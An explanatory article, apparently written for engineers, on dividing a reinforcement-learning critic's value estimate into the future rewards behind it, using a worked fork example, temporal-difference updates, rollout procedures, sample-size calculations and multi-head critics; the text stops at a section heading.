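# Decomposing a State's Estimated Value into the Future Rewards Behind It

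## What a value estimate adds up, and what can be divided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Besides the function that chooses actions, many agents learn a second function, called a critic, which takes the agent's current situation and outputs a single number, an estimate of all the reward still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent.

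A value estimate is a single number. An estimate of 8 may reflect a large reward far in the future, a series of small rewards soon, or a large reward combined with a likely penalty. An engineer who wants to know why an agent behaves as it does, or whether it pursues the goals its designers intended, has to tell these cases apart. Several procedures divide the estimate among particular future rewards, but they do not all divide the same quantity.

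### Rewards, returns and the critic

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment, for instance the position of every piece on a game board. In each state the agent takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and pays a reward, which may be zero or negative. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written π. Rewards that come later count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The return from a state is the discounted sum

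G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step taken from that state.

The return usually differs from run to run because the policy or the environment involves chance. The true value of state s under policy π, written V^π(s), is the average return over all runs that start in s and follow π. It depends on the policy, so a better policy would have a higher true value in the same state. The critic's estimate is V̂(s), and the residual is the difference V̂(s) − V^π(s).

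Suppose an agent is at a fork, in state A, with a discount factor of 0.9. On the left-hand path, the first step gives a key bonus of +1 and leads into a corridor. The second step gives no reward. The third step, in a chest room, gives either +10 from a chest, with probability 0.8, or −5 from a trap, with probability 0.2, and the episode ends. The right-hand path has three coins worth +2 each, one on each of three successive steps. The trained policy always goes left, and the critic's estimate for A is 8.0.

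The key, the chest, the trap and the coins are reward sources, meaning named kinds of reward that a program can log separately. A reward event is a single reward at one time step, such as the reward for the second coin.

### How the estimate loses track of its sources

Most critics learn by some form of temporal-difference (TD) learning. The agent takes a step, and the program compares the old estimate with a slightly better informed one, made up of the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, s′. The gap between the two is the TD error:

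δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

The update then moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new figure: V̂(s) ← V̂(s) + αδ.

Suppose that early in training the estimates are 4.0 for A and 5.0 for the corridor. The agent goes left and picks up the key. The new figure for A is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5, so the TD error is 1.5, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for A rises to 4.15. Of the 5.5, only the 1 can be traced to a specific reward, because the other 4.5 is copied from the corridor's estimate after discounting. The agent has not yet reached the chest room in this run, and the update doesn't record whether the corridor's 5.0 came from chest rewards, from chest rewards minus a few trap penalties, or from the network's random initial weights. A corridor full of coins with the same estimate would have produced the same 4.15. Over thousands of updates, value moves backwards from state to state without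 any record of the rewards it came from.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the rule with a driver who leaves the office predicting a 30-minute trip home. Five minutes later, at the car, the driver sees rain and predicts another 35 minutes. The TD error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10 minutes, and it can be computed before the driver meets any traffic. The error is not divided between the highway and the side streets. The chapter's alternative, the Monte Carlo method, waits until the driver is home and uses the actual total of 43 minutes. That total doesn't depend on other estimates, but it is also a single sum, so a critic that learns from complete returns has no record of where the reward came from either.

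Discounted expected rewards add up to a value, but they cannot be recovered from that value alone. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each, with a discount factor of 0.95. Flying up has a value of 3.26 and flying down has a value of 3.52. These are action values, usually written Q, which give the expected return after a given first action. The 3.26 comes from a single reward on the fifth step, 4 × 0.95⁴. The 3.52 comes from one coin on each step from the second to the fifth, 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 + 0.81. Both routes give 4 points before discounting, and their values differ by only 0.26, but they have no reward source in common. Removing the treasure would reduce the upper route's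 value to zero, while removing any one coin would reduce the lower route's value by less than a point.

### The exact sum behind the true value

For the true value, an exact division does exist. Suppose that the reward at each step k is the sum of what the separate sources pay, r_k = Σ_c r_{c,k}, where c runs over the sources. Then, for runs that start in s and follow π,

V^π(s) = E[Σ_k γ^k r_k] = E[Σ_k γ^k Σ_c r_{c,k}] = Σ_c E[Σ_k γ^k r_{c,k}] = Σ_c V_c(s)

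The first equality is the definition of the true value, and the second substitutes the separate rewards from each source. The third groups the terms by source, using linearity of expectation (the average of a sum is the sum of the averages). With infinitely many steps, this regrouping is valid if rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Each source's term is its component value V_c(s), the expected discounted reward from that source alone under the policy trained on all of them. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) prove the same identity for action values in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They point out that it is less restrictive than it seems, because each source's reward can depend on the state in any way, however complicated, as long as the rewards add up to the total.

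Grouping by time step in place of source gives a second division of the same total:

V^π(s) = Σ_k γ^k E[r_k]

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) divides the value estimate by both source and time, so that every source has its own expected reward at every future step. An investigator can add up the resulting grid to get a total for each source or for each step.

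In the example at the fork, the components of V^π(A) are these:

| Reward source | Payment | Step | Probability under the policy | Discount | Component value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | +1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chest | +10 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 6.48 |
| Trap | −5 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Coins | +2 each | 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1.00, 0.90, 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | | 6.67 |

The same 6.67 splits by time step into 1.00, 0, and 5.67. The chest and the trap never give rewards in the same run, but their components still add without correction because linearity of expectation does not require the rewards to be independent. The coins have a component of zero because this policy never reaches them. Going right would be worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, so the policy's choice is better by 1.25.

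The identity holds only if every component describes the same policy, a condition that is easy to break in practice. Suppose each source has its own learner, which computes the most it could get from A if only that source mattered. The key learner computes 1.00 and the chest learner 6.48. The trap and coin learners would both go right, for 0 and 5.42. These values add up to 12.90, which no behaviour can earn, since the agent cannot take both paths. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed that an agent made of such parts behaves suboptimally if every part learns by Q-learning, which evaluates the next action that looks best for that part alone. The agent reaches a globally optimal policy if every part instead learns by Sarsa, which evaluates the action the agent actually takes next.

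With the policy held fixed, the true value is also linear in the size of each reward. In matrix form, (I − γP)v = r, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, r the expected reward in each state and v the values. If r is a weighted sum of vectors, one per reward source, then v is the sum of the corresponding value vectors with the same weights. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) uses this to save computation by solving one linear system for each of two rewards, which gives the expected payoff at every combination of reward sizes. At the fork, a chest with a reward of c gives going left a value of 0.19 + 0.648c. Doubling the chest's reward to 20 raises V^π(A) to 13.15.

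The formula is unreliable once the agent can adapt. If the chest's reward is below about 8.07, going right is the better choice, and a retrained agent would presumably learn to take the coins, but the formula still gives the value of walking left. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) scores footballers' actions by a weighted sum of expected tactical rewards. Because of this limitation, it treats a change of weights as a sensitivity analysis of the learned values and makes no claim about what players would be worth under a new policy.

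### Where the critic departs from the true value

The true value can be divided into averages because it is an average of sums. This does not automatically carry over to the critic's estimate V̂, which is the output of a fitted function, usually a neural network. An ordinary critic has no separate quantities inside it that add up to its output by definition. If V̂(s) happened to equal V^π(s), the true value's components would at least add up to V̂(s), but in general their sum differs from it by the residual.

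Recent work on language models gives an idea of how large the gap can be. In this setting, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the reward often comes only at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers check the critic with rollouts, which are runs of the policy from a chosen state with every reward logged. They have the model finish the same partial text many times and average the rewards, which gives its success rate from that point. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) used 256 continuations for each state. The estimates of a critic trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard method for training a policy and a critic together) scattered widely around these averages, particularly at states of intermediate value, and the error generally grew as the text got longer.

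The scatter follows a pattern that *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes as "value flattening", in which the critic gives similar values to all the states within one response. The critic is trained towards the same final return for every state in a response, so the training loss favours estimates that lie close together. In *Hista and Numca* (2026), with the policy frozen, a critic trained only on stored rollouts produced estimates almost identical to the average reward of a whole group of answers. Dividing such an estimate among the rewards ahead of one state would mean dividing an average that comes largely from other states. These critics face a hard case because the only reward comes at the very end. A critic in a game with rewards every few steps may well do better, but an investigator has to measure that before relying on it.

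For the agent at the fork, the residual is 8.0 − 6.67 = 1.33, and no reward that arrives accounts for it. The critic could in effect be putting the chest's probability at 91 percent instead of 80, or it could be right about the chest room and be counting the key at 2.33. Both explanations fit the residual equally well. Multiplying every component by 1.2 would make the column add up to 8.0, but only by assuming that the error is spread proportionally over all the sources, which the residual gives no reason to believe.

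### Four questions about one number

"Where does this value come from?" can therefore mean at least four things, and the answers can differ for one and the same state.

The environment and the policy determine which rewards arrive. The table above shows these rewards for A, and it would be the same if we replaced the critic with a random number generator.

The critic's estimate, V̂, may not reflect any reward that is actually available. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. The researchers then moved the coin around and compared the critic's output on 950 images. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a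 coin made no discernible difference. All the reward logged on those test levels would come from the coin, but the critic's output had come to depend on where the coin used to be.

A reward component's size is a poor guide to whether it determines the choice of action, because that choice depends on differences between actions. If the first step from A earned a bonus of +4 in either direction, the bonus would be the second-largest component of V^π(A) but would not affect which way the agent should go. MacGlashan and colleagues make the same distinction with a measure they call influence, which compares the direction in which the policy would improve with and without a given component. A large component has low influence if the agent collects about the same amount whatever it does.

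In agents with a separate critic, the policy chooses the action, and the critic only helps to train the policy. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall of CoinRun permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. An agent acting on that estimate would have stayed there or come back, but the trained agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. Even a perfect account of the critic's estimate would therefore have given a wrong prediction of what the agent did next. An agent can also pursue something that was never a source of reward. In another of their games, only opening chests gave reward, each chest took one key, and there were twice as many chests as keys in training. When the agent was moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them.

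A penalty can shape a policy so thoroughly that the finished agent hardly ever incurs it. The penalty's component value is then close to zero, so counting the rewards the agent receives won't show that training needed it. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, studied a simulated driving agent that learns a table of action values, with a penalty of 100 for leaving the road. Leaving the road ends the episode, so a run that reaches the goal never contains that penalty. The researchers replayed the complete log of training updates from the same starting table, with the penalties for safety and task events set to zero and the rest of the log unchanged. The original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 test positions. The agent from the altered replay reached it from none and left the road all 40 times. The replay altered only the final 1,200 episodes of a longer course of training, so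 the agent failed even though its table still held what it had learned earlier.

The size of that effect depended on the task. On a straight road, the replay without penalties made no difference (40 successes out of 40 either way), but in a stage with a crossing pedestrian it cut successes from 34 to 10.

A replay of this kind holds the data fixed, whereas in real training an agent that had never received the penalties would have driven differently, ended up in other places and learned from other experiences. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes training the altered learner on the old log from letting it act again and collect new data. Rege proves that replay results do not in general determine what would happen with new data, and gives an example with a simple two-choice learner in which the two effects have opposite signs, so an experience can appear helpful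 in the replay but harmful when the learner collects its own data.

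## Counting the rewards that arrive in rollouts

Component values are averages over runs, so the most direct way to measure them is to run the agent from the chosen state many times and record what it collects. This requires a simulator that can return to that state, the trained policy, and the code that computes the reward. At the fork, every run from A logs the key and then either the chest or the trap. Over enough runs, the averages approach the component values calculated above.

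The procedure has seven steps:

1. List the reward sources, and check on a few runs that their payments add up to the total reward at every step.
2. Log each payment in the units that the critic's training used.
3. Put the environment and the agent's memory back into state s, with a new random seed.
4. Run the policy with the same randomness it had in training, until the episode ends or H steps have passed.
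5. Multiply each payment that arrives after k steps of delay by γ^k.
6. Average over the runs, separately for each source and each delay.
7. Report an interval beside every average.

With n runs, the entry for source c at delay k is

M_{c,k} = γ^k · (1/n) · Σ_i r_{c,k}^{(i)}

where r_{c,k}^{(i)} is the payment from source c at delay k in run i. Adding the entries for one source over all delays gives an estimate of V_c(s), and adding up the whole grid gives an estimate of V^π(s).

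### Which rewards to log, and in what units

The reward code usually already lists the sources. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent lands a spacecraft, MacGlashan and colleagues found nine terms, including a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing, penalties for using the main and side engines, and a reward for each leg that touches the ground. Other terms may be elsewhere, such as a time penalty in the code that wraps the environment. If any are left out, the check in step 1 will show it because the sum will be wrong.

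The units matter because many programs change the reward before the critic learns from it. DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and +1, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. At the fork, clipping would make the chest, the key and each coin worth 1 and the trap −1. Going left would then be worth 1 + 0.648 − 0.162 = 1.49, with the key as the largest component. Going right would be worth 2.71, so an agent that learned from clipped rewards would presumably take the coins.

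According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), if all non-zero rewards are larger than 1, clipping changes the objective to collecting positive rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets. With Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards unchanged and normalises the critic's training targets, the agent hunted ghosts. A table that lists rewards in game points would be misleading for the clipped agent, because it would give ghosts more weight than they had in training.

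An investigator can undo a linear rescaling by applying its inverse to the critic's output. Some agents pass their targets through a nonlinear function that compresses large values, so the components no longer add up. With a square root, for example, rewards of 9 and 16 become 3 and 4, but their sum becomes 5. It is better to record the uncompressed rewards and apply the inverse function to the critic's output. If the environment involves chance, the average recorded return and the inverted output may still differ slightly, because averaging compressed returns is not the same as compressing their average.

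Shaping rewards are extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning. The best-known kind starts from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 2 at A, 3 in the corridor, 5 in the chest room and 0 after the episode ends. The shaping rewards are then 0.7, 1.5 and −5, which sum to 0.7 + 1.35 − 4.05 = −2 after discounting. This total equals −Φ(A) on any path, since the terms in between cancel. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) states the same relation for optimal values, that shaping lowers the value of a state by its potential. A perfect critic that learned with this shaping would give A a value of 4.67. An investigator who left the shaping rewards out of the log would compare that with 6.67 and wrongly conclude that the critic was off by 2.

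Other terms added to the reward also need their own rows. Soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for robot control, adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, and MacGlashan and colleagues treat this bonus as another component. Language-model training often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, and sometimes one for length. Such a penalty needs a row if the code subtracts it from the reward, because the critic then learns to predict it, but not if the code only adds it to the policy's training loss.

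### Returning to the state

A reset has to restore everything that affects what happens next. This is easy when a language model generates text, because the state is just the text so far. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) feed the partial text back to the model and sample new continuations. They note that Gym, a widely used programming interface for reinforcement-learning environments, only allows resets to the start of an episode. Outside text generation, the investigator must save and restore the simulator's internal state or replay the actions that led to s.

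Replay takes longer than restoring a saved state. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, trained agents that operate phone and computer interfaces. In their phone environment, restoring a saved state took 2.97 seconds and replaying ten steps took 15.7. In their computer environment, the times were 3.21 and 11.3 seconds. Replay may also end in a different state if a page loads late or an animation is still running.

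The state of an agent that works on a computer includes the file system and the memory of running processes. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes these as interdependent, so that restoring one without the other leaves the agent in a state that never occurred. *SPROUT* (2026) avoids this problem for coding agents by forbidding background processes, so everything that persists is on disk. It saves the disk and the agent's context after every turn.

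The random number generator is the exception. It needs a new seed for each rollout, or all the rollouts will be identical.

An exact reset can make rollouts a poor comparison for the critic, because it also restores hidden details that the critic doesn't see. Suppose the game places either a chest or a trap in the room when it generates the level. Every rollout from a saved copy of A would then end the same way, and the chest entry would be either 8.10 or 0. The critic's input shows only the fork, so the best estimate it could learn is the average over levels, 6.48. To measure that average, the investigator has to resample the room's contents for each rollout, using their probabilities given what the agent has observed so far.

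If no reset is possible, the remaining option is to pool ordinary runs that pass through states similar to s. The entries then describe the whole group, so if the chest is already open in some of these states, its entry will be too low for the ones where it is still closed.

### Acting and stopping

V^π(s) is an average that includes the policy's random choices. Many programs turn this randomness off for testing and always take the most probable action, which evaluates a different policy. Suppose the agent at the fork had gone right one time in ten during training. Rollouts with sampled actions would average 0.54 from the coins and 6.55 in total, while rollouts with the most probable action would average 0 from the coins and 6.67 in total. A critic trained on the sampled behaviour should be compared with the first pair of figures.

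The rollouts must also use the policy whose value is being decomposed. *ProAct* (2026) says that rollouts by its language-model agent take too much computation, and uses a random policy to finish the games instead. This gives a quick training signal, but it could badly misstate which rewards make up the agent's own value, because a random policy at the fork would collect coins that the trained agent never touches.

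To find out which rewards the critic was trained to predict, the investigator should sample rollouts from the training environment. Rollouts in the deployment environment show which rewards the agent will collect there. These rewards can be very different, as they were when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun.

Tasks without a natural end also need a horizon H. If no reward is larger than 1 in size, the part of the value that arrives later is at most

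γ^H + γ^{H+1} + γ^{H+2} + … = γ^H/(1 − γ)

Ruggeri and colleagues use this bound for their own split of the value by time step. Keeping the omitted part below 0.1 takes 44 steps with γ = 0.9 and 688 steps with γ = 0.99. If rewards can be as large as R, the bound is R times larger, so a maximum reward of 10 raises the 44 steps for γ = 0.9 to 66.

The bound assumes the largest possible reward at every later step, so the true loss is usually much smaller. Three steps are enough from the fork because the episode ends after the third, but stopping after two would lose 5.67 of the 6.67. With γ = 1, which Kazemnejad and colleagues use for mathematics problems, the bound is infinite and each rollout has to run to its end.

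Stopping a rollout early and letting a value model estimate the rest defeats the purpose of dividing a value, because the last entry would be another undivided estimate with errors of its own. *ReST-RL* (2025) argues that stopping early in this way lowers the variance, assuming the model's errors average out to zero.

### How many rollouts it takes

In each rollout from A, the chest contributes a discounted reward of 8.1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The standard deviation of this contribution is 8.1 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 3.24. Averaging over n rollouts divides this by √n, so a standard error of 0.1 requires (3.24/0.1)² ≈ 1,050 rollouts. The 95 percent interval is then about 6.48 ± 0.2. Halving the interval's width would require four times as many rollouts.

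| Entry | Mean | Standard deviation per rollout | Rollouts for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 1.00 | 0 | any number |
| Chest | 6.48 | 3.24 | 1,050 |
| Trap | −0.81 | 1.62 | 263 |
| Total | 6.67 | 4.86 | 2,362 |

Estimating the total takes more rollouts than estimating any of its parts. A run that finds the chest also avoids the trap, so the two entries are positively correlated and their variances can't just be added. The safest way to get an interval for the total is to compute it from the total of each run.

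Poiani, Metelli and colleagues (2024), in *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, work out where in a rollout this uncertainty comes from. If n_t rollouts reach step t, the variance of the estimated total is Σ_t f_t/n_t, with

f_t = γ^{2t} Var(R_t) + 2 Σ_{t′>t} γ^{t+t′} Cov(R_t, R_{t′})

Here R_t is the reward at step t. If only the first reward varies, long rollouts waste effort and the investigator should run many short ones. If the only reward comes at the end, as in reaching a goal, any rollout that stops before the end is wasted. Since nobody knows the f_t in advance, Poiani and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates them from a first batch and then decides how long the next rollouts should be. In the fork, all the variance comes from the third step, so shorter rollouts would not help.

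The number of rollouts needed depends on the question. A hundred rollouts from A give a total with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.95, which is narrow enough to establish that the critic's 8.0 is too high but far too wide to measure the excess of 1.33 well. With sixteen rollouts the interval is ±2.4, and it is uncertain whether the critic overestimates at all.

Language-model research often uses samples of that size. Rewards there are usually 0 or 1, so the average of W independent rollouts from a state with value V has a variance of V(1 − V)/W (*The Critical Horizon*, 2026). Kazemnejad and colleagues use nine continuations per state during training and 256 as a reference, which give standard errors of 0.17 and 0.03 when V = 0.5. *Hista and Numca* uses 20 continuations as its reference. The standard error at the same value is then 0.11, which is rather imprecise for a ground truth.

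*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured the error on grade-school mathematics problems against a reference of 32 continuations. The average error was 0.29 with two continuations, 0.22 with four, 0.07 with eight and 0.06 with sixteen. These figures probably understate the error of the small samples, because each sample was a subset of the 32 reference continuations.

Generating even nine continuations for every state in training takes a lot of compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that each training iteration took up to twice as long as with a critic for a model of 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one of 1.1 billion. An investigator who only wants to explain a handful of states needs much less compute.

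Rewards at the end of a long chain of choices take more rollouts to estimate. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) analyses a chain in which one wrong step forfeits the reward. If the agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it succeeds in 12 percent of runs over 20 steps but only 0.5 percent over 50. The number of rollouts needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to this probability, so it grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Starting several branches from the same state does not help, because every branch has to get through the same remaining steps.

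An event with probability 0.001 per rollout takes about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Events this rare can still change a state's value noticeably. If the corridor floor collapsed in one run out of a thousand, with a penalty of 1,000 on the second step, the collapse would contribute −0.9 to the value of A, a larger penalty than the trap's. A study with 1,000 rollouts would have a 37 percent chance of missing it.

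For this reason, an entry of zero also needs an interval. If an event never occurs in n rollouts, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If none of 1,050 rollouts reaches the coins, the investigator can report a coin entry of at most about 0.015.

The simplest way to reduce the number of rollouts needed is to use known probabilities in place of random outcomes. If the game's code contains the chest's probability, the investigator can credit every visit to the room with 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48. The chest entry is then exact after one rollout. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language models, which already compute a probability for every possible next token. At each position, it averages over all possible tokens instead of using only the sampled one. For expected counts of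 particular phrases, this lowered the variance by about 99 percent compared with plain sampling using the same amount of computation. The method would suit a reward given for certain words.

The gain was much smaller for rare events that depend on the whole text. For these, Re and colleagues started from importance sampling, which draws runs from a different distribution that produces the event more often, then reweights each run by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Their addition cut the variance by a median of 12 percent. Importance sampling itself can raise the variance if the substitute distribution is a poor choice.

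### Showing only the most likely path

A table of averages doesn't show the order of events, and a reader may find a single sequence easier to follow. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) build such a sequence by taking the most probable transition at every step. They translate its states and outcomes into plain terms, such as being next to a monster or reaching the goal. In a survey, 82 participants tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of a single action. The survey measured preferences, so it isn't evidence that the explanations were accurate.

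At the fork, the most likely path goes through the key and the chest and has a return of 9.1. This path leaves out the trap, which occurs in one run out of five, and its return is too high by 2.43. Choosing the most likely step each time also may not give the most likely path. Suppose one branch has probability 0.6 and then splits evenly into two paths, each with probability 0.3. If the other branch has probability 0.4 and doesn't split, it is the most likely path, but choosing the most likely first step misses it.

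Ruggeri and colleagues raise the same objection, using the example of a simulated taxi with limited fuel. Each move has a 10 percent chance of failing in traffic while still burning fuel. In one state, heading south most likely leads to a pickup at step 2 and a drop-off at step 7, but the taxi also has a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6, at a penalty of 100. A single path can show either the delivery or the breakdown, and a small difference in probability determines which one appears. Printing a few complete rollouts beside the table would show the sequence of events without hiding the risk.

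### Rollouts in a learned model

Thousands of real runs may be infeasible for a robot or a car. The policy can instead act in a world model, a network trained to predict the next state and reward. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so small errors build up. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none of them eliminates the problem.

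*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the return. If each step adds a state error of about ε, the state is off by about kε after k steps, and the predicted reward is off by roughly the same amount. Over H steps, these reward errors add up to a total proportional to εH². The total error from the reward prediction itself grows only in proportion to H.

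*Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared real and predicted driving under identical actions. The similarity between real and predicted internal states fell from 0.438 after one step to 0.371 after five, while the error in the predicted reward grew. The model also predicted crashes and other severe penalties too often, which would inflate the entries a safety investigator cares about most.

This test may have been easier than a real rollout, because the actions came from a recording. In a real rollout, the policy chooses actions based on the predicted state. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) points out that an error in the state then also changes the next action, which changes every later state.

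No general correction is available, because the errors can go either way. The pretrained models in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) tended to underestimate how well robot policies performed, while those in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier than they were. Better designs help. For example, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses an ensemble of 100 models instead of the usual handful, and a normalisation layer that limits how much error builds up.

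A biased world model can also hide a critic's error. If the model gave the chest a probability of 0.9, rollouts from A would give 1 + 7.29 − 0.41 = 7.89. The critic's 8.0 would seem almost right, and the investigator would stop looking for the error.

### Checking against an exact calculation

In a small environment with known probabilities, dynamic programming gives the component values without any sampling. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

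V_c(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) [r_c(s,a,s′) + γV_c(s′)]

For the chest, this gives 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the chest room, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 in the corridor and 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48 at A. Comparing these figures with the rollout table is a good test of the logging code. A common mistake is to discount every reward one time too many, which would turn 6.48 into 5.83, far outside the interval with 1,050 rollouts.

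Ruggeri and colleagues used dynamic programming as the ground truth for their taxi example. They explain that it is rarely used on larger problems because it needs the transition probabilities and doesn't scale to large or continuous state spaces. A practical approach is to test the rollout code against it on a toy version of the task, then apply the code to the full one.

In some larger systems, a state's value under perfect play can be computed exactly without rollouts. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, studied language-model agents that repair faults in a computer network, over 31,480 turns. They judged that rollouts would take too many resources at that scale, so they replayed each episode in a symbolic model of the network and counted how many repairs were still necessary after every action. They discarded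 any episode in which the symbolic model differed from the real environment even once, which removed 9.1 percent of the turns. The counts assume perfect play, but the weakest agent repaired only 18 percent of its networks, so its own expected reward was very different.

### A key that pays nothing

Suppose the designers remove the key's bonus of +1, and the chest opens only for an agent that carries the key. The rollout table for A now has 6.48 for the chest and −0.81 for the trap, for a total of 5.67. The agent should still go left. The key has no entry because it gives no reward, even though the agent would lose the chest's entire 6.48 without it.

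The Keys and Chests game of Langosco and colleagues works this way, as do the shields in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The agent there earns +1 for each apple and −1 for each collision with a monster. A shield protects the agent but earns nothing, so its benefit appears only as penalties the agent avoids.

A partial remedy is to log unrewarded events as well, with their frequency and delay. Ruggeri and colleagues do this for the taxi's refuelling stops. With 9 units of fuel, the taxi most likely refuels between steps 4 and 12 and picks up its passenger from step 18 onwards. This order suggests that the trip depends on the fuel but does not prove it. Comparing runs with and without the key does not prove a dependence either, since those runs may differ in other ways. At the fork, every run takes the key, so no such comparison is possible.

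The direct test of how much the chest reward depends on the key is to delete the key from the agent's inventory in the corridor and run the same policy from there. The chest entry falls to zero. This result cannot go into the table as another component, because removing either the key or the chest lowers the value by the same 6.48, which comes from a single reward. Methods that give credit to earlier steps, such as taking the key, have to divide that amount among the steps.

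Logging the keys also helps determine whether the agent has learned to value them for their own sake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers this possibility for a game in which only chests give reward. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys behaves almost like one that values only chests, so the two would produce nearly the same rollout table. They behave differently in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where only the agent that values keys makes long detours to collect keys it cannot use.

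### Why the critic plays no part

The seven steps use the critic only to choose the units. So as long as the policy doesn't use the critic to choose its actions, the table describes only the policy in its environment. This makes the table a useful standard for judging the critic, but it doesn't show what the critic has learned to predict.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show how much the rewards that arrive in rollouts can differ from those an agent's value estimate is based on. They list several causes, including differences between the training and test environments, systematic bias in the learning method, and training on stored experience. One of their agents learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of stored games. It learned both its action values and which future states those values were based on. The agent overestimated its risk of going bust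 after drawing a card, so it stopped drawing early. Rollouts use the real deck, so they would give the correct risk but would not reveal the overestimate that made the agent cautious.

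## Learning a separate prediction for each source or time step

Rollouts measure the rewards the policy collects, but not what the critic predicts. An engineer who can still change the training code can instead train a critic with several outputs, one for each reward source or future time step. The training program sums the outputs when it needs a single value, and the individual outputs remain available for inspection.

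### One output per reward source

Engineers call these outputs heads. The heads usually share most of the network, known as the trunk, and each has its own final layer. Every head has its own TD error, which depends only on the reward from its own source and its own estimate for the next state:

δ_c = r_c + γV̂_c(s′) − V̂_c(s)

In the early update at the fork, a critic with one output had an estimate of 4.0 for A and 5.0 for the corridor. Suppose that a critic with four heads starts from the same totals:

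| | Key | Chest | Trap | Coins | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for A | 0.50 | 4.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Estimate for the corridor | 0 | 5.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Reward received | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New figure for A | 1.00 | 5.04 | −0.54 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Estimate for A after the update | 0.55 | 4.104 | −0.504 | 0 | 4.15 |

The total still rises to 4.15, but each part of it is now labelled. The two versions would agree throughout training if the critic were a simple table of values. In a neural network they diverge, because the program minimises each head's squared error separately, so errors of opposite sign no longer cancel.

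Robotics researchers use critics of this kind. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives a state-value critic one head per reward component and computes a separate TD error for each. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses two heads, one for the task and one for grasping, and notes that the split helps most when estimating values is the bottleneck in learning. If the number of sources varies, a single network can take the source as an input. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) does this for a robot that must reach a sequence of goals. The network predicts the return for one goal at a time, and the program adds up the predictions.

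All of these designs need the reward in separate parts, so someone must rewrite any reward code that returns only a total. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code with named components. Checking that the components add up to the original reward at every step is as necessary here as in the rollout procedure, though it would not catch a misleading name.

### Which action the heads evaluate

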